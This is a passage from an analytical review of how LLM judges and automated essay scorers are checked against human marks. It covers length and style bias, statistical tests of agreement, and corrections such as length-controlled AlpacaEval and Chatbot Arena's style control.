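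These cues probably explain only a small part of the agreement between models. If a cue correlates at 0.2 with each of two models' marks, it contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to their agreement. Even several such cues would leave most of the 0.74 agreement unexplained. The rest could come from other shared cues, a shared ability to recognise quality, or both.

The difference between models and examiners may also be smaller than it looks, because noise in marks weakens their correlations with other variables. If reliability was 0.3 for the examiners and 0.9 for the models, the examiners' marks would correlate with vocabulary only about 60% as strongly as the models' marks, even if both responded to vocabulary in the same way. A small effect in the models' marks could therefore easily look negligible in the examiners' marks.

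OPRAISE describes the models as "oversensitive" to language. This conclusion depends on treating the examiners' marks as the truth. OPRAISE does so explicitly in its validity analysis, but acknowledges elsewhere that the marks are not a perfect measure of quality. The data show that the models and examiners responded differently, but not whether a wider vocabulary deserved the extra credit.

The same assumption affects another of OPRAISE's findings, that models gave middling marks to very good and very bad essays. An essay that an examiner marked at 75 typically received several points less from the models. Some of this would happen even if the models were perfect, because the essays with the highest marks include some that the examiner happened to mark generously. The spread of the models' marks was also only 47% to 82% of the examiners', but noise in the examiners' marks would produce a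 gap too. If agreement between two Cambridge examiners would be about 0.47, a perfect marker's spread would be √0.47, or about 69%, of an examiner's. Gemini's spread at Cambridge was only 47% of the examiners', so noise probably doesn't explain all of its tendency toward middling marks there.

### Matching the marks without matching the order

Telling a model what marks to expect can correct its average mark without making it better at distinguishing good essays from bad ones. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested five language models on several kinds of physics work, including 55 scripts of five short essays each. Without examples, the models marked the essays more harshly than human markers did. When given marked example essays, the models came close to the human average, but the correlation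 between their ranking of the scripts and the human ranking remained near zero.

Yeadon and colleagues give the example of five essays that deserve marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same five marks in reverse order has exactly the right average and spread but ranks the worst essay first. An organisation that compared only averages would not detect the error.

The near-zero result is imprecise. With 55 scripts, a correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.27 to 0.27, and the human marks came in steps of five points, which produced many ties. Yeadon and colleagues also emphasise that unreliable human marks limit any conclusion about agreement. If the human markers barely agreed on the order of the essays, even an excellent model couldn't match their ranking.

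The models agreed more closely with human markers on tasks that left less room for interpretation, with rank correlations above 0.6 on structured questions and above 0.83 on scientific plots. When the researchers gave the models false solutions to structured questions, the marks became less accurate, but the models still ranked the answers in largely the same order. High agreement on one kind of physics work therefore did not reliably predict high agreement on another.

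### Does agreement show shared values?

No More Marking, a British company, has drawn a more optimistic conclusion from its own data. It sells a service in which judges compare two pieces of pupils' writing and choose the better one, and a statistical model turns many of these choices into scores. Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's director of education and chief executive, report in *The black box of AI assessment* that two humans choose the same piece about 85% of the time, while the company's AI judges agree with humans 82% to 83% of the time. They take this to suggest that the AI broadly values the same things in children's writing as people do. The company makes the same inference in its guide to the service.

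Christodoulou and Wheadon recognise the main difficulty, which is that an AI could, in an extreme case, simply measure essay length and so be highly reliable without being valid. Their agreement figures don't rule out a milder form of this, in which humans and AI both give length too much credit.

A baseline would help to interpret the 82% to 83%. Judges who tossed coins would agree on half the pairs. A judge who always chose the longer piece would do better, depending on how closely human scores follow length. If scores and lengths are normally distributed and correlate at r, the share of random pairs that this judge would order in the same way as the scores is:

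share of pairs in the same order = 0.5 + arcsin(r)/180°

The result is 71% for the SAT essays that Kobrin and colleagues studied, where r was 0.62, and 85% for the TOEFL essays that Lee and colleagues studied, where r was about 0.89. These were final scores on other tests, so they can't show how well the rule would work on No More Marking's pairs, but they show that agreement above 80% need not require much beyond length. Christodoulou and Wheadon don't report how often the longer piece won.

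They also report that pupils' scores from AI judges correlate from one session to the next about as strongly as scores from human judges, and that they rise with age along the curve earlier research would predict. Both results are evidence that the AI does not judge at random. They are weaker evidence against a shared cue such as length, because pupils who write long pieces may continue to do so, and older children usually write more than younger ones.

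No More Marking also reviews strong disagreements between human and AI judges. According to its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, all the large disagreements so far have resulted from human error. Christodoulou and Wheadon mention judges who pressed the wrong button or were misled by poor handwriting. These explanations are plausible, and an AI that ignores handwriting may well be fairer. But reviewing disagreements can only reveal cues that one side uses and the other doesn't. If humans and AI both prefer a long, weak story to a short, good one, nobody reviews the pair because they agree.

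High overall reliability can also conceal disagreement with the human judge. In No More Marking's *An AI marking case study*, one teacher agreed with the AI on 62% of pairs, only 12 percentage points above chance, yet the reliability of all the judgements was 0.88. The company recommends that AI make 90% of the judgements, and with that mix the reliability figure mostly reflects how consistent the AI judgements are. The teacher may have disagreed with the AI because her pairs were close in quality, but the reliability figure can't show whether they were.

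Christodoulou and Wheadon have a commercial interest in the result, and their article ends by inviting schools to try the service. They say they have not found a way to trick the AI judges into giving undeserved marks, but that they still have to try this systematically and make comparisons with tests of reading and mathematics.

### What a regulator would accept

Williamson's working paper for Ofqual concludes that agreement with human marks is not sufficient evidence of validity on its own. The paper sets no rules, but it repeats that using AI as the sole means of deciding a student's mark would break Ofqual's existing regulations.

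The value of agreement as evidence depends on what the developer claims the program does. Williamson takes four possible claims from earlier work on automated scoring. A program might predict human marks, complement human raters by measuring some aspects of writing better than they do, replicate human marking with all its faults, or improve on it. Agreement alone supports only the claim of prediction, because a program can produce the same marks by an entirely different method. Perfect agreement would count against a claim of improvement, since a program that corrected the raters' mistakes would have to disagree with them.

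Williamson observes that the evidence that a program's marks are valid can often be no stronger than the evidence for the human marks. She cites Bennett and Zhang, who suggested in 2015 that automated and human marks could be interchangeable if the human marks had a complete validity argument and the program matched them almost perfectly. They thought it unlikely that any examination would meet the first condition.

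Experts can at least inspect the features and weights of a feature-based scorer, as Bennett and Ben-Simon's committees did, but a language model has no such list to inspect. Williamson points out that, without further evidence, an examination board couldn't tell whether a model had marked only the first half of a student's answer.

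## Length preference in LLM judges and in the human votes that check them

Developers often use LLM judges to evaluate chatbots because most questions people ask have many acceptable answers, so there is no answer key. To check a judge, they collect human votes on some of the answer pairs it compared and count how often the judge and the people choose the same answer. A shared preference for longer answers raises that count.

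*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for checking LLM judges against human votes. Six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. The researchers also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the reply they prefer. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the researchers recorded a tie if its verdict changed. The table gives the results for the first part of each question.

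| | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two judges who choose at random | 50% | 33% |

The figures that excluded ties became better known, but excluding ties removed about a third of the comparisons. Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the two chatbots, from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better.

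Other developers have since used such votes as the standard of correctness. For example, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which proposes panels of several models as judges, treats Chatbot Arena votes as ground truth when comparing these panels with single judges.

Whether a shared preference for length is a fault depends on what the judge is for. Zheng and colleagues set out to approximate human preferences, and a judge that favors long answers as much as people do is approximating them. Chehbouni and colleagues' objection to assuming that human scores are valid applies when a developer takes the same agreement as evidence that the preferred answers are correct or useful. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote by personal preference, so their votes are better evidence of what they like than of what is true.

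Zheng and colleagues found that two models can get similar scores from GPT-4 but very different scores on a knowledge test. They compared two versions of a small model, Vicuna-7B, one trained on about 3,000 selected conversations and the other on a far larger collection. GPT-4 gave them average scores of 5.95 and 6.00 out of 10, but they scored 37.3 and 47.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a few good conversations can quickly teach a model the style GPT-4 prefers. A helpful chatbot doesn't need to do well on every knowledge test, but a developer who saw only GPT-4's scores would have missed the difference on MMLU.

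### How much agreement a length preference can add

Suppose a judge and a group of voters compare pairs of equally good answers, and nothing connects their choices except length. If v is the share of pairs in which the voters choose the longer answer, and j is the judge's share, then:

agreement = v × j + (1 − v) × (1 − j)

| How often the judge chooses the longer answer | Agreement if voters choose it 60% of the time | Agreement if voters choose it 75% of the time |
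|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 55% |
| 80% | 56% | 65% |
| 100% | 60% | 75% |

If voters had a mild preference for length and chose the longer answer 60% of the time, a judge that chose it at the same rate, but independently of the voters, would match only 52% of their votes. A judge that always chose the longer answer would match 60%. A developer who selected judges by agreement would therefore favour the one that exaggerated the voters' preference.

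A mild shared preference for length, however, explains little of the agreement between LLM judges and people. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, with three human annotators and GPT-4 judging each of 21,690 pairs of answers. The annotators and GPT-4 all leaned towards the longer answer, the annotators slightly more. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time. If the annotators' rate had also been 60%, the shared preference alone would have produced a kappa of only 0.04, ignoring ties. The actual kappa was 0.49 between the annotators and GPT-4, and 0.54 among the annotators.

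An average rate can hide a stronger effect in some pairs. If the judge and the voters always chose the longer answer in the same fifth of the pairs and each chose at random in the rest, each would choose the longer answer 60% of the time, but kappa would be 0.20. Watts and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this happened, since GPT-4's preference was fairly steady across that range of length differences, and both its preference and the voters' weakened once the difference exceeded 100 words. They suspect that the longest answers contained gibberish, because many of the models wrote these languages poorly.

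### Padded lists

A stronger preference for longer answers can exist without lowering agreement much. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the numbered lists in 23 answers without adding information. They then put each rephrased list in front of the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%).

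On the Chatbot Arena votes, excluding ties, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-4 87%. The three rates were within four percentage points of each other, even though GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 almost always preferred padded answers and GPT-4 rarely did. With ties included, the gap was wider (54% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Claude-v1, compared with 64% for GPT-4), but much of it arose because the two weaker judges often changed their verdict when the order of the answers was swapped.

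The padded-list test doesn't depend on human votes, because the researchers knew that the extra words added nothing. Without human votes, though, it can't show whether people share the weakness. GPT-4 did well on the test but may still have preferred longer answers, since repetition is easy to spot and most long answers are long for other reasons.

### A measure that compares two kinds of mistake

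Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, studied ordinary answers instead. They first had one model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog about Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare them. When the answers differed enough in length, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one. The researchers acknowledged that this preference might be fair, since the longer blogs could have been better.

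They therefore turned to HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between chatbot replies. People in this collection also tended to choose the longer reply. Saito and colleagues wanted to know whether LLMs could replace people in labelling training data, and for that purpose they considered it irrelevant whether longer replies were really more helpful, provided that the model and the people reached the same conclusion. On this definition, a length preference is a bias only where the judge departs from the human choice:

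verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees, given that people preferred the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees, given that people preferred the longer answer)

A positive value means that the judge matches people better when they prefer the longer answer. Suppose a judge and some voters compare 100 pairs with these results:

| | Judge chose the longer | Judge chose the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| **People preferred the longer** | 54 | 6 |
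| **People preferred the shorter** | 16 | 24 |

The judge disagrees with 16 of the 40 votes for a shorter answer (0.40) and 6 of the 60 votes for a longer one (0.10), so its verbosity bias is 0.30. Its overall agreement rate of 78% doesn't show this imbalance. In Saito and colleagues' data, verbosity bias was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. The two models differed much less on this measure than in the padded-list test.

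The verbosity bias measure can't detect a preference for length that the judge and the human voters share completely. If a judge reproduced every human vote, its measured bias would be zero, however much the voters favoured length.

The formula can also give a positive result when the judge favours length no more than people do. Suppose a second group of voters replaced the judge, each group preferred the longer answer in 60 of the 100 pairs, and the two groups agreed on 70 pairs. Both would choose the longer answer in 45 pairs and the shorter in 25, and they would disagree on the remaining 30, with 15 in each direction. The formula would give 15/40 − 15/60, or about 0.13. The result would be 0.33 if the groups agreed on 65 pairs and each preferred the longer answer in 70.

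Some of GPT-4's 0.328 may therefore come from a shared preference combined with ordinary noise. Comparing the number of disagreements in each direction avoids this problem. In the table, the judge chose the longer answer against the human vote 16 times and the shorter one 6 times, so it favoured length more than the voters did. The two groups of voters disagreed with each other equally often in each direction.

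### Long answers with false claims

To compare how length and accuracy affect judges, researchers need answers whose errors they already know. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, and corrected by hand those that did not follow the instructions. Some answers were accurate, some contained invented names or bad advice, and some imitated the mistakes of people learning English. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, GPT-4 and Claude-1.

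Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to win about 64% of the time.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
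| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| No factual errors but poor grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

All four groups preferred the longer of the two correct answers, which may be reasonable, since 100 accurate words can convey more than 50. It is harder to defend rating the long answer with several minor errors above the short correct one, as GPT-4, Claude-1 and the crowd workers all did. The experts rated those two almost equally. A developer who checked GPT-4 against the crowd workers would have seen them agree on this ranking, and might have taken that as a sign that GPT-4 was right.

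When the errors were major, the two models and the experts preferred the short correct answer, and only the crowd workers still favoured the long one. The crowd workers were therefore more easily misled than the models, whose judgments they might have been asked to check. Wu and Aji made the crowd workers wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice, which ensured that they spent some time on each pair but not that they looked up the facts.

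Grammar had the opposite pattern. The experts rated the ungrammatical answer well above the one with major factual errors, but both models rated it lower. The models evidently disliked poor grammar more than the experts did. This shared dislike would raise the models' agreement with each other and lower their agreement with the experts, so comparing the models' votes with the experts' could reveal it.

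A shared preference for length didn't produce high agreement overall. Kappa was 0.51 between the two models but only 0.09 to 0.14 between either model and either group of people, and 0.08 between the two groups of people. The ratings imply that GPT-4 would choose the longer of the two correct answers about 90% of the time, Claude-1 about 82%, and crowd workers and experts each roughly two-thirds. This suggests that the models' preference was strong enough to make them agree often on such pairs, whereas other factors influenced the people's choices too much for their weaker preference to have the same effect.

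Watts and colleagues also found that when the annotators considered both answers to contain invented claims, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases, while the annotators did so in 53%. After looking through examples, the researchers concluded that a confident falsehood misled GPT-4 more easily than it misled people.

More recently, *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) presented complete research ideas in different writing styles without changing their content, and reported that style biased LLM judges' evaluations. To tell whether human raters respond to the same cue, researchers would also need people to rate the same versions.

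### Pairs that people had tied

Another way to look for a length preference that people don't share is to test the judge on pairs they rated as ties. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Audio Judge* with models that listen to speech. They converted conversations from Chatbot Arena into speech and selected tied pairs in which one reply was at least five tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other. GPT-4o-Audio and the three versions of Gemini Flash they tested all chose the longer reply significantly more often than the shorter one.

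The tied pairs show that these judges' choices follow length, but they don't show that people's choices follow it less. The same result could arise if judges and voters gave length equal weight. When one reply is much longer, people who like length will record a tie mainly if something offsets it. The longer reply may have been worse in other ways, or the voters may have happened to overlook some of its strengths. A judge doesn't share the voters' lapses, so on average it would still prefer the longer reply. Even a judge that ignored length could favor the longer replies in tied pairs, if longer replies were usually better and voters sometimes failed to notice.

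The preference had little effect on the overall result. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the chatbots correlated with the human ranking at 0.90. Manakul and colleagues explain that ties made up only about a fifth of the data and that the length preference did not favour particular chatbots.

That balance would end if one developer trained its chatbot to give longer replies than its competitors' chatbots. The developer would have an advantage in every close comparison, and the ranking could change even if its replies were no better. Length-controlled win rates are meant to prevent this by estimating how often a system would win if its answers were as long as its rival's.

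### Judges that agree with each other more than with people

Not every judge prefers longer answers. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, collected 300 answers from a small version of GPT-2, an early language model. Nine people and two locally run models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each answer from 0 to 100. The human scores correlated with answer length at 0.16, LLaMA's at 0.09 and Qwen's at −0.11.

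| | Correlation between scores | Correlation with length held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| People and LLaMA-3-8B | 0.275 | 0.265 |
| People and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.340 | 0.364 |
| LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.531 | 0.546 |

Tiwari reports the partial correlations with people, and the last one can be calculated from the published figures. The judges agreed with each other considerably more than with people, as OPRAISE's three models did on undergraduate essays, but length explained almost none of the difference. Qwen gave slightly lower scores to longer answers, so holding length fixed raised its agreement with people.

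Noise in the human scores can't explain the difference either. The nine people's scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average, which is remarkably high for ratings of open-ended answers, possibly because GPT-2's successes and failures were unusually obvious. The answers were also very short, with a median of 77 characters, or roughly a dozen words. A judge that ignores length among such answers might still respond to it when choosing between one paragraph and five.

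Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested newer judges on longer work, including learners' essays and chatbot replies. They compared three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", a commercial model called Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. On all seven sets of work with graded scores, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot replies, agreement (average QWK) in the group that included Jev was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people.

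Noisy human labels could produce this pattern, so Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at the judges' mistakes. They took Jev's 12 most confident wrong scores from each of the seven sets, 84 in all, and compared them with the language models' scores for the same work. Of the language models' 252 scores, 242 (96%) matched Jev's. About 50% would be expected to match by chance, based on how often each language model gave that wrong score to other work with the same human label on the same criterion. For the Decider's most confident mistakes, 86.5% of the language models' scores matched, compared with 47.9% expected by chance.

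These scores are mistakes only according to the human labels, some of which may be wrong. In the sets where several people rated each piece, 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes were on pieces the raters disagreed about. The judges might also have shared a cue, or applied the written criteria more literally than the people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest other possible causes, including unstated rating conventions, similar training and a reluctance to give top scores, but say they can't tell them apart with their data. Their results are evidence of a shared tendency, but not of a shared preference for length.

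One of their sets contains replies to questions from a Reddit forum, some written by Reddit users and some by ChatGPT. A rule based only on whether a Reddit user or ChatGPT wrote the reply matched 68.1% of the human labels. The seven versions of the judges matched between 65.0% and 71.7%, and none differed significantly from the rule. Individual people matched the average of the other raters only 55.4% of the time. A judge that did nothing but recognise ChatGPT's style would therefore have matched the human labels about as often as these judges did. This doesn't prove that the judges recognised its style, because ChatGPT's replies may have differed in quality.

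### Where a judge could acquire the preference

A judge might learn to favour length from human choices. Developers commonly train chatbots on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. They fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number, so that the difference between two numbers predicts which answer people will choose. In the standard version, which Saito and colleagues describe, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

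P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward that best fits their choices is higher for the longer answer by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot trained on this reward learns to write answers that score highly, and its developers may later prompt it to act as a judge. If it followed the reward exactly when judging, it would choose the longer of two equally good answers every time, so a mild preference among people could become a strong one in the model.

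The evidence for this route is indirect. People in HH-RLHF tended to choose longer replies, and Saito and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the data used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have had the same tendency. In Wu and Aji's experiment, the models had a stronger preference for length than people, as this account would predict, but in Watts and colleagues' data GPT-4's preference was slightly weaker. A more direct test would have the same model judge the same pairs before and after training on human preferences.

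Judges could also acquire habits from other training text, including text labelled by another model. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the Decider's published training data include the human labels from HelpSteer2, and that its training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger relative of Luna, to label artificial examples. Two judges from different companies can therefore have learned from the same model. A preference for length could have spread this way, but the finding doesn't show that it did. The developers of Jev and the three language models haven't disclosed their training data.

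Wu and Aji provide more direct evidence that the prompt matters. Their original prompt asked the models to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and they attribute the preference for length partly to the inclusion of detail. They then asked GPT-4 to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language in three separate prompts. For accuracy, it rated the short correct answer at 1158 and the long answer with several minor errors at 993, whereas it had rated the long answer higher with the original prompt. The gap between the long and short correct answers was 386 points with the original prompt, 375 when GPT-4 judged helpfulness and only 42 when it judged accuracy.

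Under the new prompt, the crowd workers judged accuracy alone but still rated the long answer with minor errors above the short correct one, 1036 to 963. For these voters and this judge, the new prompt would have made the judge's ranking more accurate but lowered its agreement with the voters on this comparison.

This didn't isolate the effect of the words "level of detail", because the separate prompts asked different questions. Similar wording doesn't always produce a preference for length. Tiwari's instructions told the judges to consider completeness, but their scores hardly varied with length. When a prompt asks for detail, the developer may have wanted to give some credit for length, and the human voters should then receive the same instruction.

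## Statistical checks that hold the cue fixed

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal rule for deciding when an LLM judge agrees with human raters well enough to replace them. Researchers set aside each human annotator in turn and check whether the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does, within a margin. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.

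This test requires the same people to label many of the same items, but in large projects each person often labels only a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed the requirement by swapping individual labels instead of whole annotators:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each item.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these labels.
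3. Replace one human label per item with the model's label and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat this several hundred times.
5. Pass the model if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha with the model's labels is no more than a small margin below alpha without them.

The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so alpha must stay above 0.56 after the swap.

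Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. In 49 of those 71, including the model's labels raised agreement, and the researchers suggest that in those cases the model was a better choice than another annotator from the same pool.

A shared cue can produce the same result. Suppose three of the length-led raters from the essay model, who give quality a weight of 0.3 and length a weight of 0.8, mark a large set of essays in which quality and length are unrelated. When raters' scores have the same average and spread, alpha is the average correlation between pairs of raters, which here is 0.73. A program that only counts words correlates with each rater at 0.80, so replacing one rater with it raises alpha to 0.78. This is above the limit of 0.70, so the program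 passes even though its validity is zero. A perfect judge of quality correlates with each rater at only 0.30 and would fail, because replacing one rater with it lowers alpha to 0.44.

### A simulation with a shared bias

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors limit every test that uses human labels as its reference, because a model that repeats people's mistakes agrees with their labels. They also simulated the problem by choosing one wrong label for each item in advance as a decoy. When a simulated person made an error, they had a 50% chance of choosing the decoy. In one version the model had the same tendency, and in the other only the people did. A "worse" model made errors more often than the people, and a "better" one less often.

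| | Worse models that passed | Better models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| AltRA-Test, people and model share the bias | 2% | 100% |
| AltRA-Test, only people have the bias | 2% | 91% |
| Alternative Annotator Test, people and model share the bias | 1% | 98% |
| Alternative Annotator Test, only people have the bias | 18% | 90% |

With the shared bias, AltRA-Test still rejected nearly all the worse models, but this bias affected only the errors. Even the least accurate simulated people gave the correct label at least half the time, so a model that made more errors than they did also agreed with them less. A preference for length would affect every score, and a model could follow it more consistently than people do, as the word counter does. The simulation didn't include such a model.

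When only the people had the bias, about a tenth of the better models failed because they didn't repeat the people's mistakes, which lowered their agreement with the people.

Omar and colleagues could compare the test's results with known answers on one dataset, a set of small photographs of things such as ships and frogs. People label these photographs correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when people mostly recognise the right answer, but weaker evidence that it works for chatbot replies, where people may agree for other reasons.

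People also often disagree about which AI output is better. In most of the study's datasets of such preferences, alpha was below 0.2, the minimum at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test. When human agreement is close to zero, the margin is so large that a model giving random labels can pass.

### Comparing a judge with a word counter

A researcher can find out how much agreement length could produce by scoring the same work on word count alone. For essays, the researcher uses half of the essays to fit a rule that turns word counts into marks, applies it to the other half, and calculates the same agreement statistic as for the judge. For pairs of answers, the rule is to choose the longer one.

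If the judge agrees with people no better than the word counter does, its agreement is poor evidence that it detects anything besides length, though it may. Suppose human raters give quality and length equal weights of 0.6, and the two are unrelated. A perfect judge of quality and a word counter would each correlate with these raters at 0.60, the first through quality and the second through length.

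We can test whether the judge measures more than length by adding its scores to a length-based prediction of human marks. If the judge only counts words, the prediction doesn't improve. If it judges quality perfectly, the correlation between predicted and actual marks rises from 0.60 to 0.85. Chodorow and Burstein tested e-rater this way.

### Agreement within length bands

A researcher can also sort the essays into bands of similar length and calculate agreement separately in each. Raters who agree only because some essays are longer than others will agree much less within a band. The table compares the length-led pair with the quality-led pair, who give quality a weight of 0.7 and ignore length. Lengths are assumed to be normally distributed and unrelated to quality.

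| Essays | Agreement, length-led pair | Agreement, quality-led pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Shortest fifth | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Second fifth | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Middle fifth | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Longest fifth | 0.46 | 0.49 |

If every essay had the same length, the length-led pair would agree at 0.25. The middle bands come close to this figure, but the shortest and longest fifths still contain essays of very different lengths. Using ten bands instead of five helps little, because agreement in the outermost bands would still be 0.42. Setting the bands by word count, for example 250 to 300 words, and leaving out the extremes is better.

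Narrow bands require a lot of data. With 100 essays in five bands, each correlation is calculated from only 20 essays, and an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.77. But the bands show where agreement depends on length. Raters might rely heavily on length to separate a 100-word essay from a 300-word one but ignore it among longer essays, which a single overall correlation would not show.

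### Partial agreement on real marks

Partial agreement uses all the data at once and gives one number. Its formula follows from the essay model, but real marks cause several difficulties that do not arise in the model.

The formula assumes that scores rise or fall with length in a straight line. Suppose two examiners both mark down essays that are much longer or shorter than 300 words. Their scores could have no overall correlation with length, so the formula would remove nothing, even though length produced much of their agreement. Watts and colleagues found a milder departure from a straight line, in which annotators' preference for the longer answer weakened once the difference exceeded 100 words. A plot of scores against length usually shows whether a straight line is reasonable. If it isn't, the researcher can fit a curve that predicts each rater's scores from length, then correlate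 the two raters' differences between actual and predicted scores.

Word count may also differ from the length that raters notice, which may be the number of pages an essay fills. If word count correlates at 0.9 with the length that the length-led raters perceive, their partial agreement is 0.44 instead of 0.25. A fairly small error in measuring the cue therefore leaves much of its effect in the partial agreement, and a researcher could easily mistake what remains for a shared judgement of quality. The same happens if raters share other cues that nobody has measured.

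The formula is also meant for correlations. Quadratic weighted kappa falls when one rater is harsher than another, so putting kappa into the formula mixes differences in severity with the effect of length. If the essays answer several questions and some require longer answers, the researcher should calculate partial agreement separately for each question. Otherwise, part of the correlation with length will reflect the questions instead of the raters' habits.

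### Pairs in which the shorter answer won

When people and a judge choose between two answers, the pairs in which people preferred the shorter one are the most revealing, because a judge that always chooses the longer answer gets all of them wrong. Saito and colleagues measure verbosity bias by comparing a judge's error rate on these pairs with its error rate on the rest.

A simple alternative is to calculate agreement separately for pairs where the vote went to the longer answer and pairs where it went to the shorter one, then average the two results. A judge that always chooses the longer answer matches 100% of the votes in the first group and 0% in the second, so its average is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

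But noise in the votes can make even a perfect judge look biased on these pairs. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 80 of 100 pairs, and voters choose the worse answer 10% of the time, regardless of length. They will correctly choose the shorter answer in 18 pairs and wrongly choose it in 8. A perfect judge agrees with only 18 of these 26 votes (69%), but with 72 of the 74 votes for longer answers (97%). This judge has a verbosity bias of 0.28 on Saito and colleagues' measure, not far below the 0.328 they found for GPT-4.

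### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which an LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline chatbot. The chatbot's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Developers could raise this figure by making their chatbots write longer answers. To correct for this, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if the two chatbots' answers were equally long.

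*RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training language models with preference data, summarises the method. For each chatbot, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preferences from the chatbot's identity, the instruction it answered and the difference in length between its answer and the baseline's. In simplified form:

log-odds of a win = chatbot term + instruction term + length weight × length difference

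Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing, so 0 means an even chance. The analyst fits all the terms to the judge's actual preferences, then sets the length difference to zero, leaves the other terms unchanged, and recalculates the probability of winning for each instruction. The average of these probabilities is the length-controlled win rate.

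Suppose the chatbot and instruction terms for one question add up to −0.1 and the length weight is 0.5. If the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its log-odds of winning are −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, or about a 60% chance. Setting the length difference to zero lowers the log-odds to −0.1, or about a 48% chance, so the same answer becomes slightly more likely to lose than to win.

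According to *RainbowPO*, this adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98, and made it much harder for models to gain from longer answers. The higher correlation suggests that AlpacaEval's judge had given length more credit than Arena's voters did. If both had given it the same credit, removing the effect of length from one ranking would probably have made the two less alike.

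The higher correlation doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is more valid, because the people who vote in Arena may also reward length, confidence or formatting that adds nothing.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's operators introduced a similar adjustment for human votes in August 2024, several months after length-controlled AlpacaEval. They had already been ranking chatbots by fitting a strength for each one, so that the difference between two strengths predicts how often one beats the other. Style control adds the differences in style between the two replies to the prediction:

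log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + style weights × style differences

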